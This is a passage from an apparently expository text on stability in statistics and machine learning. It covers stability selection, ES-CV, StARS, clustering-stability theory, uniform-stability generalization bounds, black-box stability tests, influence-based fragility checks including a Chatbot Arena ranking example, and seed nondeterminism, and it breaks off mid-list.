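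If the noise acts as a ridge penalty, one could instead run stability selection with an elastic net and no added noise, which Nouraie and colleagues also tried. The table shows how often each method selected at least one decoy and, after the slash, how often it selected exactly the five relevant variables among 1,000. Each row covers 200 simulated datasets.

| Observations | Decoys | Stability selection with Lasso | With jittering | With elastic net, no noise |
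|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 69.5% / 21.0% | 1.5% / 4.5% | 0.5% / 18.0% |
| 400 | 1 | 73.0% / 26.5% | 5.0% / 68.0% | 2.0% / 79.5% |
| 200 | 5 | 76.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.5% / 13.5% |
| 400 | 5 | 98.5% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 8.5% | 2.5% / 78.0% |

Ordinary stability selection chose decoys more often as the number of observations grew. With one decoy and only 100 observations, it had chosen the decoy in just 16.5% of datasets. Jittering and the elastic net solved this problem equally well, but the elastic net recovered the relevant variables more often. Nouraie and colleagues conclude that, for the Lasso in this design, the improvement comes from the ridge effect and the randomness adds nothing. An analyst who suspects decoys can therefore start with the elastic net, which also takes less computation because it doesn't need several noise levels.

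Their simulations also show that the error bound can be exceeded when exchangeability fails. In 21 of 240 settings, ordinary stability selection averaged more false selections than a bound of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's type allows, mainly because of the decoys. The jittered version stayed within the bound in all 240 settings.

These methods made little difference on real data with weak signals. Nouraie and colleagues analysed 3,083 gene measurements from 120 rats to find genes whose activity varies with that of a gene linked to Bardet–Biedl syndrome, an inherited disorder. The Lasso selected 15 genes. Stability selection selected none at τ = 0.6 and two with a threshold set from the data, while the jittered version selected five. Across 50 random splits into 80 training and 40 test rats, stability selection kept only about two genes on average, with or without jittering, and predicted worse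 than the plain Lasso.

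## Choosing a tuning parameter or a number of clusters by stability

Stability selection produces a list of variables, but analysts often want a single fitted model, which requires choosing one penalty. Cross-validation picks the penalty with the smallest prediction error. That error has three parts: noise that no model can predict, the *bias* from shrinking coefficients too far, and the *variance*, which is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A heavier penalty usually raises the bias and lowers the variance. At the penalty with the smallest total error, a slight increase adds about as much error through bias as it removes through variance, so it would make the model more repeatable with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model with every coefficient at zero is the most repeatable and is useless, so a rule based on stability must exclude it.

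### Estimation stability

Lim and Yu (2013), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, proposed a rule that reuses the fits from cross-validation. Cross-validation with V blocks, usually ten, produces V Lasso fits at each penalty λ, each with its own set of coefficients, β̂₁(λ) to β̂_V(λ).

Lim and Yu first tried to compare the coefficients directly. With correlated variables, however, different combinations of coefficients give almost the same predictions, and the distances between them varied too wildly to be useful. So they compare the fitted values Ŷₖ(λ) = Xβ̂ₖ(λ), where X contains all the observations. If Ȳ(λ) is the average of the V sets of fitted values, their variance is

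Var(λ) = (1/V) × sum over k of ‖Ŷₖ(λ) − Ȳ(λ)‖²

At the heaviest penalty all the fits are zero and agree trivially. As the penalty falls, they grow and drift apart. In some datasets they then move closer together again before overfitting separates them, and Lim and Yu read this dip as a sign that the fits are approaching the same correct solution. In other datasets the dip is hard to see because larger fitted values vary more anyway. *Estimation stability* (ES) corrects for this by dividing by the squared size of the average fit:

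ES(λ) = Var(λ) / ‖Ȳ(λ)‖²

A low ES means high stability. If a heavier penalty only halved every fitted value, the numerator and denominator of ES would both fall to a quarter of their previous values, so ES would not change.

ES is also closely related to a significance test. Yu shows that it equals 1/((V − 1)Z²), where Z is the size of the average fit divided by an estimate of its standard error. With ten blocks, an ES of 0.01 means that Z is about 3.3. Minimizing ES therefore selects the penalty at which the fit differs most clearly from zero. However, the distribution of Z is not known here, so it can't be used to calculate a p-value.

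The full rule, *ES-CV*, searches only penalties at least as heavy as the one cross-validation selects. It picks the penalty at the lowest local minimum of ES in that range or, if there is no local minimum, the penalty with the smallest ES.

The cap is needed because ES can dip by chance even when the outcome is unrelated to the variables. In that case cross-validation will probably choose the empty model, and the cap forces ES-CV to do the same. When there is a real signal, cross-validation tends to select too many variables, so the meaningful dip should lie at a heavier penalty, which the cap allows.

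Lim and Yu tested the rule on simulated datasets with 100 observations and 300 variables, ten of which were relevant. Each row of the table shows averages over 1,000 datasets.

| Correlation between variables | Noise (standard deviation) | Variables selected: CV | Variables selected: ES-CV | Prediction error: CV | Prediction error: ES-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 24.4 | 0.471 | 0.536 |
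| 0.5 | 1 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 0.830 | 0.824 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 0.722 | 0.733 |

ES-CV removed many irrelevant variables in the first setting, but its models still contained at least 14 of them on average, and at least 25 in the second setting. With highly correlated variables, the two rules chose almost the same model.

A common alternative is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which penalizes each variable in the model. *ET-Lasso* (2018) notes that criteria of this type can identify the true model in large samples under certain conditions, while cross-validation may not. In Lim and Yu's simulations, BIC selected variables better than ES-CV when there was little noise. But with uncorrelated variables and a noise level of 2, BIC selected fewer than two variables on average, although ten were relevant.

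### Smaller models of the brain

Yu used ES-CV on the brain-imaging data from the film experiment, which had 7,200 time points and 8,556 image features. Across 2,088 small cubes of brain tissue (*voxels*), the models chosen by ES-CV had an average of 24.3 features, compared with 58.8 under cross-validation. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses to held-out film clips was only slightly lower, at 0.499 compared with 0.506.

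More than half of the features were therefore almost unnecessary for prediction. The cap prevented ES-CV from choosing larger models, so the useful findings are how much smaller the models became and how little accuracy they lost. But this doesn't show that the remaining 24 features drive the tissue. In a similar experiment with photographs, Lim and Yu found that most penalties along the Lasso's path predicted about equally well, so many other rules that favour heavier penalties might have passed the same test. ES also measures the stability of the fitted values, not of the list of features. If two features are nearly identical, the fits can switch between them while ES stays low. Lim and Yu acknowledge that both rules choose from the same Lasso path and share any failure of the Lasso.

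The photograph experiment provides better evidence about which features are real. Each feature describes a pattern at one place in the image, and a voxel in this part of the brain should respond to only one area of the visual field. In Lim and Yu's plots for four randomly chosen voxels, the features that both rules selected clustered in one area, while those that only cross-validation selected were scattered across the image. The Lasso had no information about location, so the scatter is an independent reason to think that most of the extra features were spurious. Location is only a partial check, because a feature in the right area could still have the wrong size or orientation.

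### Choosing the penalty for a network

In network estimation, the penalty determines how many links the network has. Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, developed a rule for choosing it. They used it with the *graphical Lasso*, which links two genes if their activity is still related after accounting for all the other genes. StARS works as follows:

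1. Draw many random subsamples of 10√n observations. With 400 observations, each subsample has 200.
2. At each penalty, estimate a network from every subsample. For each pair of genes, compute θ, the share of these networks that link them.
3. Compute the instability of each link, 2θ(1 − θ). This is the chance that two independent runs disagree about the link. It is 0 if the link appears always or never, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the link appears half the time.
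4. Average the instability over all possible links.
5. Start with a penalty so heavy that every network is empty, lower it gradually, and stop at the lightest penalty before the average exceeds 0.05.

At very light penalties the average falls again, because almost every network contains almost every link. StARS excludes this second stable region by using the highest average reached so far.

The default cut-off of 0.05 is more lenient than it looks. For example, 100 genes have 4,950 possible links. If 495 of those links each appeared in half of the networks and the others never changed, the average instability would be exactly 0.05.

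StARS also differs from stability selection in trying to return a network that contains every true link, with as few false ones as possible. Stability selection limits false selections and so tries to return only true links. Liu and colleagues argue that StARS's aim suits the study of gene networks, because later experiments can weed out a false link, while a missing link is hard to rediscover.

They proved that StARS includes every true link with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, under two assumptions about some penalty λ₀. The first is that the expected average instability is at most 0.025, half the cut-off, at λ₀ and all heavier penalties. The second is that the estimated network contains every true link with probability approaching 1 at λ₀ and all lighter penalties. With enough data, the measured instability is within 0.025 of its expected value at every penalty, so it is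 at most 0.05 at λ₀ and all heavier penalties. StARS therefore lowers the penalty to λ₀ or below, where the second assumption implies that the network contains all the true links. That assumption already includes much of the conclusion, and the theorem does not limit the number of false links.

The table shows how StARS performed on simulated networks. The first number in each cell is the percentage of selected links that were real, and the second is the percentage of real links that the method found. In "hub" networks, a few central genes each link to many others, while in "neighbourhood" networks, genes mostly link to those near them.

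| Network | Observations | Genes | StARS | Cross-validation | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 400 | 100 | 64 / 87 | 14 / 100 | 18 / 100 |
| Hub | 400 | 100 | 46 / 100 | 16 / 100 | 22 / 100 |
| Neighbourhood | 800 | 40 | 72 / 95 | 14 / 100 | 97 / 99 |
| Hub | 800 | 40 | 44 / 100 | 24 / 100 | 49 / 100 |

With 100 genes, StARS gave networks with far fewer false links than the other methods, although in the neighbourhood network it missed 13% of the real links. With 40 genes and more data, BIC did better, partly because it used all 800 observations while the StARS network came from a subsample of 282.

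Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz (2016), in *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models*, later reduced the computation by calculating bounds on the instability. They also found that networks were more accurate when small groups of connected genes, as well as single links, had to be stable.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Clustering has no outcome to predict, so the analyst can't compare settings by prediction error, and stability is an attractive alternative. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the general procedure. For each number of clusters k, starting from 2, the analyst clusters many perturbed versions of the data and averages the disagreement over all pairs of partitions. The analyst then chooses the k with the lowest average disagreement.

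Suppose the data form four clusters at the corners of a square. With k = 2, the algorithm might separate left from right in one sample and top from bottom in the next. With k = 5, it has to split one of the four clusters, and which one depends on the sample. Only k = 4 produces the same clustering in every sample.

Published versions differ in how they compare partitions. Ben-Hur and colleagues (2002) drew overlapping subsamples and compared the partitions on the shared points. Lange and colleagues (2004) used subsamples with no points in common, so they had to extend each partition to the other's points, for example by training a classifier on the cluster labels. *Consensus clustering* records, for each pair of objects, the share of runs including both that put them in the same cluster. If the clusters are stable, nearly all of these shares are close to 0 or 1.

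Disagreement tends to rise with k even in data without any clusters, which favours small values of k. Lange and colleagues therefore divide it by the disagreement that remains after randomly shuffling the cluster labels. Others divide it by the disagreement in artificial data without clusters, made by shuffling each variable separately. Such data can also help show whether there are any clusters at all. The basic procedure can't do this, because a single cluster is always perfectly stable, so the search has to start at k = 2.

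### A wrong number can be perfectly stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) challenged the idea that the wrong number of clusters, k, makes a clustering unstable. K-means looks for the k centres that minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. If a single partition is best for the whole population, the best partition of a sample approaches it as the sample grows. Two large samples then give almost the same partition, whether or not k is right. Instability persists only if several partitions tie for best, which usually requires a symmetry that real data rarely have.

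One of their examples has points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. There are clearly two clusters, but suppose the analyst asks for three, so that K-means has to split one interval. The average squared distance to the centre is 4/3 in an undivided interval and 1/3 in one that is split in half. If each interval holds half the points, splitting either one gives an overall average of 0.833, and chance decides which one K-means splits. Now suppose the left interval holds 49% of the points and the right one 51%:

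- splitting the right interval gives 0.49 × 4/3 + 0.51 × 1/3 = 0.823
- splitting the left interval gives 0.49 × 1/3 + 0.51 × 4/3 = 0.843

If the sample is large enough, the best partition now always splits the right interval, so three clusters are perfectly stable although there are only two. By a normal approximation, K-means would still split the left interval in about 45% of samples of 100 points and 10% of samples of 10,000, but practically never in samples of 100,000. If the points are spread evenly over a single interval, every k is stable in large samples although there are no clusters.

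### The reply: compare how fast instability disappears

Shamir and Tishby, in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, accepted the theorem but argued that the speed at which disagreement vanishes still distinguishes good values of k from bad ones. With samples of m points, the disagreement is typically about c/√m, where c depends on k. As m grows, the disagreement goes to zero for every k, but the ratios between the disagreements for different k remain.

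This explains the example with two intervals. With k = 2, the boundary is at 8, in the middle of the empty gap, so moving it slightly doesn't reassign any points. With k = 3, there is another boundary at 14, inside the right interval, where any small shift reassigns points. Three clusters are therefore less stable than two at any sample size, even though the disagreement approaches zero as the sample grows.

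Such small differences remain measurable. If the analyst checks m pairs of points, two partitions will disagree on an expected m × c/√m = c√m of them, a number that grows with the sample size.

Shamir and Tishby proved their claim for three bell-shaped clusters on a line, with neighbouring centres a distance μ apart and with 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the points. For large m and well-separated clusters, the disagreement is

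- at least e^(−μ²/32)/(7√m) with k = 2
- at most 1.1e^(−μ²/8)/√m with k = 3
- at least 0.4/√m with k = 4

At μ = 8, this makes three clusters at least 50 times as stable as two, and the advantage over four is even larger. In simulations with samples of 32 to about four million points, the method did not fail more often as the samples grew.

A second paper by Shamir and Tishby, *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, extended the result to k-means on a wide range of distributions. Their *On the Reliability of Clustering Stability in the Large Sample Regime* covered several other families of algorithms. Their results concern whether an analyst can identify the most stable k, and they say explicitly that the most stable k need not be a good one. For example, if two of three clusters are close together and the third is farther away, k = 2 can be the most stable. In their test on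 recordings of five speech sounds, the most stable k was three, because the vowels tended to merge.

Stable clusterings tend to have boundaries that run through sparse regions, but this isn't guaranteed. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that instability is low if few points lie near the boundaries. They also constructed examples in which a partition is stable even though many points lie near its boundaries.

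### What this means in practice

These theorems assume that K-means always finds the best partition. In practice it starts from random centres and often stops at a partition that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Von Luxburg argues that this weakness helps the stability method. With two well-separated bell-shaped clusters, k = 3 and a suitable way of choosing the starting centres, K-means splits one of the two clusters, and each is split in about half the runs, even with unlimited data. Running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the best result, as many programs do, would remove some of this useful instability.

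With too few clusters, the result can be stable or unstable depending on the data. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example where K-means with k = 2 is stable even though the data has three clusters, two of them close together. It therefore proposes choosing k by a trade-off instead of by stability alone.

von Luxburg considers the method promising for K-means when the data contain a few compact, well-separated clusters, around ten rather than a hundred. An analyst can safely reject a very unstable k, but if several values are stable, the most stable isn't necessarily the best. As of 2010, no study had thoroughly compared the different versions of the procedure, and in von Luxburg's experience, correcting for the number of clusters often made no difference. If the true clusters are long or oddly shaped, K-means can only cut them into compact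 pieces, and then it matters little whether it uses five pieces or seven.

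## Changing or removing a few training examples

The checks described so far leave out a large part of the data, often half. Learning theorists instead replace a single training example and measure how much the predictions change. They do this to study overfitting, because an algorithm whose predictions barely change when any one example is replaced cannot have memorized its training data.

### Uniform stability and its weaker forms

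Let S be a training set of n examples drawn independently from one source, and let A_S be the model that an algorithm A produces from S. The loss ℓ(A_S, z) measures how wrong this model is on an example z. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the strictest of the standard definitions. An algorithm has *uniform stability* γ if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S′, z)| ≤ γ

for every training set S, every S′ that differs from S in one example, and every example z on which one might compare the two models. (Their own version removes an example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it at most doubles the change.)

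The weaker forms replace some of these worst cases with averages. *Hypothesis stability* is the average change in loss over random training sets and random new examples. *Error stability* measures only the change in a model's average loss, so a lower loss on one example can cancel a higher loss on another. *On-average stability* is the average change in loss on the example that enters or leaves the training set.

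The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new object by a vote of the k most similar training objects, is stable on average but not in the worst case. Removing a training object can change a new object's label only if the removed object was among its k nearest neighbours. If the removed object is chosen at random from n training objects, this happens with probability k/n. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, the label of a random new object therefore changes at most 0.05% of the time. But there can always be a new object whose neighbours vote three to two, and removing one of them can flip its label, so the worst-case change is as large as possible.

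### Why a stable algorithm cannot overfit by much

The *training error* is a model's average loss on the examples it learned from, and the *true error* is its expected loss on a new example. Bousquet and Elisseeff relate the gap between them to stability with a short argument:

1. Pick a training example zᵢ and draw a new example z′ from the same source. Let S′ be the training set S with z′ in place of zᵢ.
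2. The model A_S has never seen z′, so its expected loss on z′ is the expected true error.
3. The model A_S′ did see z′ in training. Since z′ and zᵢ come from the same source, its expected loss on z′ equals the expected loss of A_S on zᵢ, which is the expected training error.
4. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference between the losses of A_S and A_S′ on the same example z′. Their training sets differ in one example, so this difference is at most γ.

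The last step needs only the average difference, so on-average stability equals the expected gap. Uniform stability is a stronger condition, useful for guarantees about a single training set.

A program that stores its training examples, answers those correctly and gets everything else wrong has γ = 1, because adding an example to the training set changes the loss on it from 1 to 0. The gap between its error rates on new and training examples can also be 1. At the other extreme, a program that ignores its data and predicts a good outcome for every breast cancer patient has γ = 0. Its average error rate is therefore the same on new patients as on training patients, but that rate may be high.

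Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that, for classifiers that output only a label, γ is either 0 or 1 when the loss counts mistakes, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function. To get useful results for classification, they study classifiers that output a numerical score, with a loss that changes gradually as the score approaches zero.

### Guarantees for a single training set

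Most analysts have only one training set, so they need more than a statement about averages. With M as the largest possible loss, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + γ + (2nγ + M) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The proof uses *McDiarmid's inequality*, which implies that a quantity is usually close to its average if no single example can change it much. Replacing one example changes the true error by at most γ and the training error by at most γ + M/n, so the gap between them is usually close to its average.

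Regularized regression is a case where one can calculate γ. Suppose that a linear model predicts outcomes between 0 and 1 from vectors x of length at most 1. The algorithm chooses the coefficients w that minimize the average absolute error plus λ‖w‖², and the analyst rounds predictions below 0 up to 0 and predictions above 1 down to 1, so that M = 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem then gives

γ ≤ 1/(λn)

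Each example's error has a weight of only 1/n in the average, and the penalty limits how far the coefficients move to fit it. The table shows what this implies for different penalties and sample sizes.

| Penalty λ | Examples n | Largest change from one replacement, γ | Limit on the gap, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | none (above 1) |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
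| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Ten times as much data or a penalty ten times as heavy makes the algorithm ten times as stable. Adding data is better, because at λ = 1 the penalty keeps every prediction below about 0.5, although outcomes run up to 1. As λ grows further, the model approaches the program that ignores its data.

Analysts usually lower the penalty as they collect more data. If λ is 1/√n, then γ is also 1/√n, and the 2002 bound does not shrink as n grows. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) was the first paper to improve on it. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) came within a factor of log n of the best possible result, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed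 that factor. The next table compares the part of each bound that depends on stability, leaving out constants and the effect of δ. It assumes M = 1, a million examples and γ = 1/√n.

| Bound | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | √n × γ | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrak | √γ | 0.03 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ × log n | 0.014 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ | 0.001 |

The newest bound multiplies γ by a constant of at least 33, so the old bound is still smaller for the regression with λ = 1 and 1,000 examples.

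Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, proved that the newest bound cannot be improved except in its constants. For any large enough n and any γ and M, Dewasurendra constructed an algorithm with uniform stability γ whose gap reaches the size the bound allows, with about the probability it allows. The construction is artificial and typically uses a number of features that grows exponentially with n. Still, the result implies that a better guarantee for a real algorithm has to use some other fact about the algorithm, such as the shape of its loss.

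### Stochastic gradient descent

The regression result applies to the exact minimum of a penalized loss, which neural network training does not reach. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) instead analyses the training procedure, *stochastic gradient descent*. This procedure picks a random training example, moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that example, and repeats this many times.

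Imagine two runs, on S and on S′, that start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order. At each step, the chance of picking the one example that differs is 1/n. Such a step moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. At every other step the two runs use the same example. If the loss is *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped as in linear regression, and the steps are not too large, a shared step never moves the weights further apart. Adding up all the steps gives

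γ ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to this limit, whatever the size of the dataset. Short training therefore keeps γ small. If the loss includes a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖², shared steps pull the two runs together, and γ is at most 2L²/(μn) no matter how long training lasts. (Because both runs make the same random choices, these results don't tell us what happens when the seed changes.)

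The loss of a neural network is not convex, so even a shared step can drive the runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + αb, where b measures how sharply the loss curves. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the runs are identical until the differing example first comes up. The chance that this happens within the first t steps is at most t/n. By the time it does happen, the steps may already be so small that the runs have little room to diverge. If the step size at step t is at most c/t, then after T steps γ is at most proportional to

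T^(bc/(bc + 1)) / n

With 10,000 examples and ten passes through them, T = 100,000. This expression is then 0.03 if bc = 1 and 3.2 if bc = 9. The loss cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 3.2 is uninformative.

The analysis helps explain some tricks that practitioners already used. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, reduces b. Clipping large gradients limits L, and dropout, which zeroes a random part of each update, reduces L. But the analysis requires the step size to shrink much faster than is normal in practice. By step 100,000, it has to be a hundred-thousandth of its limit at the first step.

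### Why worst-case bounds say little about large networks

Nobody can calculate γ directly for a large network, because that would require finding the largest change over all pairs of neighbouring training sets and all test examples. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes this search as usually intractable for deep networks.

However, if a network can fit any training set perfectly, we know without a search that γ takes its largest possible value. Suppose a photograph x is not in the training set, and the trained network labels it a cat. If we replace one training example with x, labelled "dog", the retrained network fits this example too, so the loss on x with that label falls from 1 to 0. Hence γ = 1, and the bounds allow any gap between training error and true error, even though such networks often predict new data well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for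 Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) likewise reports that classical stability bounds can be vacuous for models that fit their data exactly.

One option is to restrict the data or the networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which certain deep networks are stable even though they fit their training data exactly. The other option is to use weaker definitions of stability, as much of the modern theory does, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

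Stability can help even when a model fits its training data perfectly. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy give the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. Its training error is zero, which is useless as an estimate of its true error. A useful estimate is the *leave-one-out error*, which tests each example on a model trained without it. With 10,000 training examples, the hypothesis stability of this classifier is at most 1/10,000. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for this weaker form of stability then implies, with 95% confidence, that the true error is at most 0.084 above the leave-one-out error.

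Nobody can retrain a large network once for every example. Its developers hold out a test set instead, which measures the true error without any assumption about stability.

### Can reruns certify that an algorithm is stable?

When mathematical analysis gives no useful value for an algorithm's stability, an analyst can still test it by changing or removing a few training examples and rerunning the algorithm. Some methods require this kind of evidence. For example, the *jackknife* builds prediction intervals from leave-one-out errors, and proofs that these intervals contain the outcome as often as they should typically assume that the algorithm is stable.

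Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied what such runs can establish if the analyst assumes nothing about the algorithm or the source of the data. Uniform stability is unsuitable for this purpose because it covers every possible dataset, including ones that the source would never produce. Kim and Barber therefore call an algorithm stable if removing one of n training examples changes its prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most r. Their test is simple:

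1. Divide the available data into κ separate datasets of n examples each.
2. Train the algorithm twice on each dataset, once with all n examples and once without the last.
3. Compare the two predictions for a new case, and count how often they differ by more than ε.
4. Certify the algorithm as stable if the count is low enough that an unstable algorithm would produce it with probability at most α.

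If r* is the true probability of a large change, the chance that the test certifies a stable algorithm is, for moderate κ,

α × ((1 − r*)/(1 − r))^κ

Kim and Barber proved that no test can do better than this one if it must keep the rate of false certificates at α for every algorithm and every source of data. Resampling the data thousands of times or simulating new datasets therefore can't improve on it, even though it uses each example in only one dataset. The table shows the consequences for an algorithm whose predictions never change, with α and r both set to 10%.

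| Available data, as a multiple of n | Best possible chance of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 22 | 100% |

The first row applies to anyone who wants to train on all the available data. In that case, a perfectly stable algorithm gets its certificate 11% of the time, whereas issuing certificates at random with probability 10% would be just as valid and need no data.

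The proof modifies the stable algorithm to return a very different model when the training data contain one particular value, and to behave exactly as before otherwise. If this value is just common enough in the population, the modified algorithm is unstable. But if the value is missing from the analyst's data, resampling will never produce it, and a simulation is very unlikely to. A test that rarely certifies the modified algorithm as stable can therefore rarely certify the original. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as straight lines, doesn't help, because the trigger is in the training procedure.

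This argument needs data that can take infinitely many values. If the outcome is only yes or no, an analyst could try both. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to data with finitely many possible values and also assumed a limit on computation. They found that an analyst can overcome a shortage of data only if the possible values are few enough to try essentially all of them, which is easy for a yes-or-no outcome but impractical for photographs.

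The number of training runs also limits the chance of certifying a stable algorithm, however much data there is. The formula is the same, with the number of full-size training runs the analyst can do in place of κ. With five runs and the settings in the table, the chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm is at most 17%. For a model that costs millions to train, this limit will often matter more than the amount of data.

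Despite these theorems, reruns still give definite information about the dataset at hand, such as whether dropping one patient changes a prediction. But even a hundred reruns without a change don't establish how the algorithm would behave on another sample of the same size. Anyone who reports such a result as a property of the algorithm is assuming, roughly, that the available data contain everything that could trigger a large change. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the report should state and defend it.

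One can also certify stability without a test by using knowledge of the algorithm. The penalty in the regression above guarantees stability, and so does averaging over many resamples, as a later section explains. Kim and Barber also suggest a weaker target, which is stability given the observed data when only one new example is random. This would be enough for the jackknife and may be easier to test, but they left the question open.

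### Removing the most influential observations

Random resampling rarely leaves out exactly the observations on which a conclusion depends. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for those observations deliberately. They want to know the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a finding. Trying every possibility is out of the question, since there are about 10²³ ways to remove 10 observations from 1,000. They use an approximation instead:

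1. Give every observation a weight of 1, so that removing it means lowering its weight to 0.
2. Use calculus to find how fast the result changes as each weight falls. This rate is the observation's *influence*.
3. Rank the observations by how far their removal would push the result towards a reversal.
4. Add up the predicted changes from the top of the list until the total is large enough to change the sign of the effect or make it lose significance.
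5. Repeat the original analysis without these observations.

The last step costs one extra analysis. If the conclusion does change, the fragility is a fact and no longer an approximation.

Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse certain results from high-profile economics studies, even where the standard errors were small. This can happen even with a simple average. Suppose a loan programme raises incomes by 0.02 standard deviations on average, and individual changes follow a bell curve. With 40,000 households, the standard error is 0.005, so the effect is four standard errors from zero and bootstrap samples would almost never reverse its sign. But the 1% of households with the largest gains average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, which contributes 0.027 to the overall average. Without them, the effect is negative. A larger sample would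 shrink the standard error, but removing the top 1% would still reverse the sign.

Conversely, a finding from a small sample can survive the deliberate removal of its most favourable examples but fail under random resampling. If a study of 100 households finds an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the standard error is also 0.1, and about 16% of bootstrap samples would reverse the sign. Removing the most favourable 1% means removing one household, which would typically lower the effect only to about 0.075.

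When removing a few observations changes a finding, how much that matters depends on whether those particular observations could plausibly have been absent. Chance alone is unlikely to remove exactly the 400 households with the largest gains, but Broderick and colleagues argue that data do not go missing purely by chance. Surveyors fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and some answers get lost in processing. If the households that gained most were also the most likely to move away, a study could lose many of them. Researchers also want to apply their findings to other populations, whose composition will differ in ways that a random sample doesn't reproduce.

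The approximation works best when few observations are removed, because it assumes that each observation's influence, as measured on the full data, stays the same after the removal. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity in single cells, argues that this limitation matters little, because a conclusion that changes only after many removals is not fragile.

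A more serious problem is that the method measures the influence of each observation separately and adds the results. Suppose two extreme observations lie close together and pull a regression line almost through themselves. Each has very little influence, because the line already fits it and the other would hold the line in place. Removing both could change the line's slope greatly, but the method would rank them near the bottom of its list. An analyst can therefore confirm a reversal that the method finds by rerunning the analysis, but can't rule one out because the method finds none.

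### Two votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two AI models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model uses the votes to give each AI model a score, chosen so that the difference between two scores best predicts how often one model beats the other. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, moved first place from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview.

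In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much smaller model. One voter preferred Vicuna-13b's answer to a question about making Python code installable, and the other preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's ideas for programming projects to put on a student's CV. Such upsets have unusual influence because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a loss counts against a score in proportion to how likely a win was. Losing a match with a 90% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as losing an even one. The calculation doesn't use the content of the answers, so removing other surprising losses could have had the same effect.

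The result shows that the order of these two models was fragile, but not that the whole ranking was. Unlike in the loan example, where the standard error was small, random resampling would probably also have swapped the two models in many of the reruns. Even if each model had been in only 1,000 votes, chance would typically change its number of wins by 10 to 15, which is more than enough to reverse a lead that depends on two votes.

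## How much results change with the random seed

Every perturbation in the last section changed the data. A new random seed changes only the random choices a program makes as it runs. The bounds for stochastic gradient descent don't cover this case, so the evidence comes mainly from measurements.

The seed usually fixes a neural network's starting weights, the order of its training examples, which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step, and any random changes to the examples, such as cropping or mirroring a photograph. If the same program divides the data into a training set and a test set, the seed fixes that split too. A language model also uses random numbers after training. It gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random.

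### How a rounding error becomes a different model

Many researchers fix the seed so that others can repeat their run. Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues point out in *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) that fixing the seed doesn't make the result less sensitive to chance, because a different seed can still change it.

Even the same seed may not give the same model. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on an OpenAI forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units that work in parallel, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software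 version and which unit finishes first.

During training, such a difference can grow:

1. Two runs start from the same weights and read the same examples, but at some step they add up the gradient in a different order. The two results differ in about the seventh digit.
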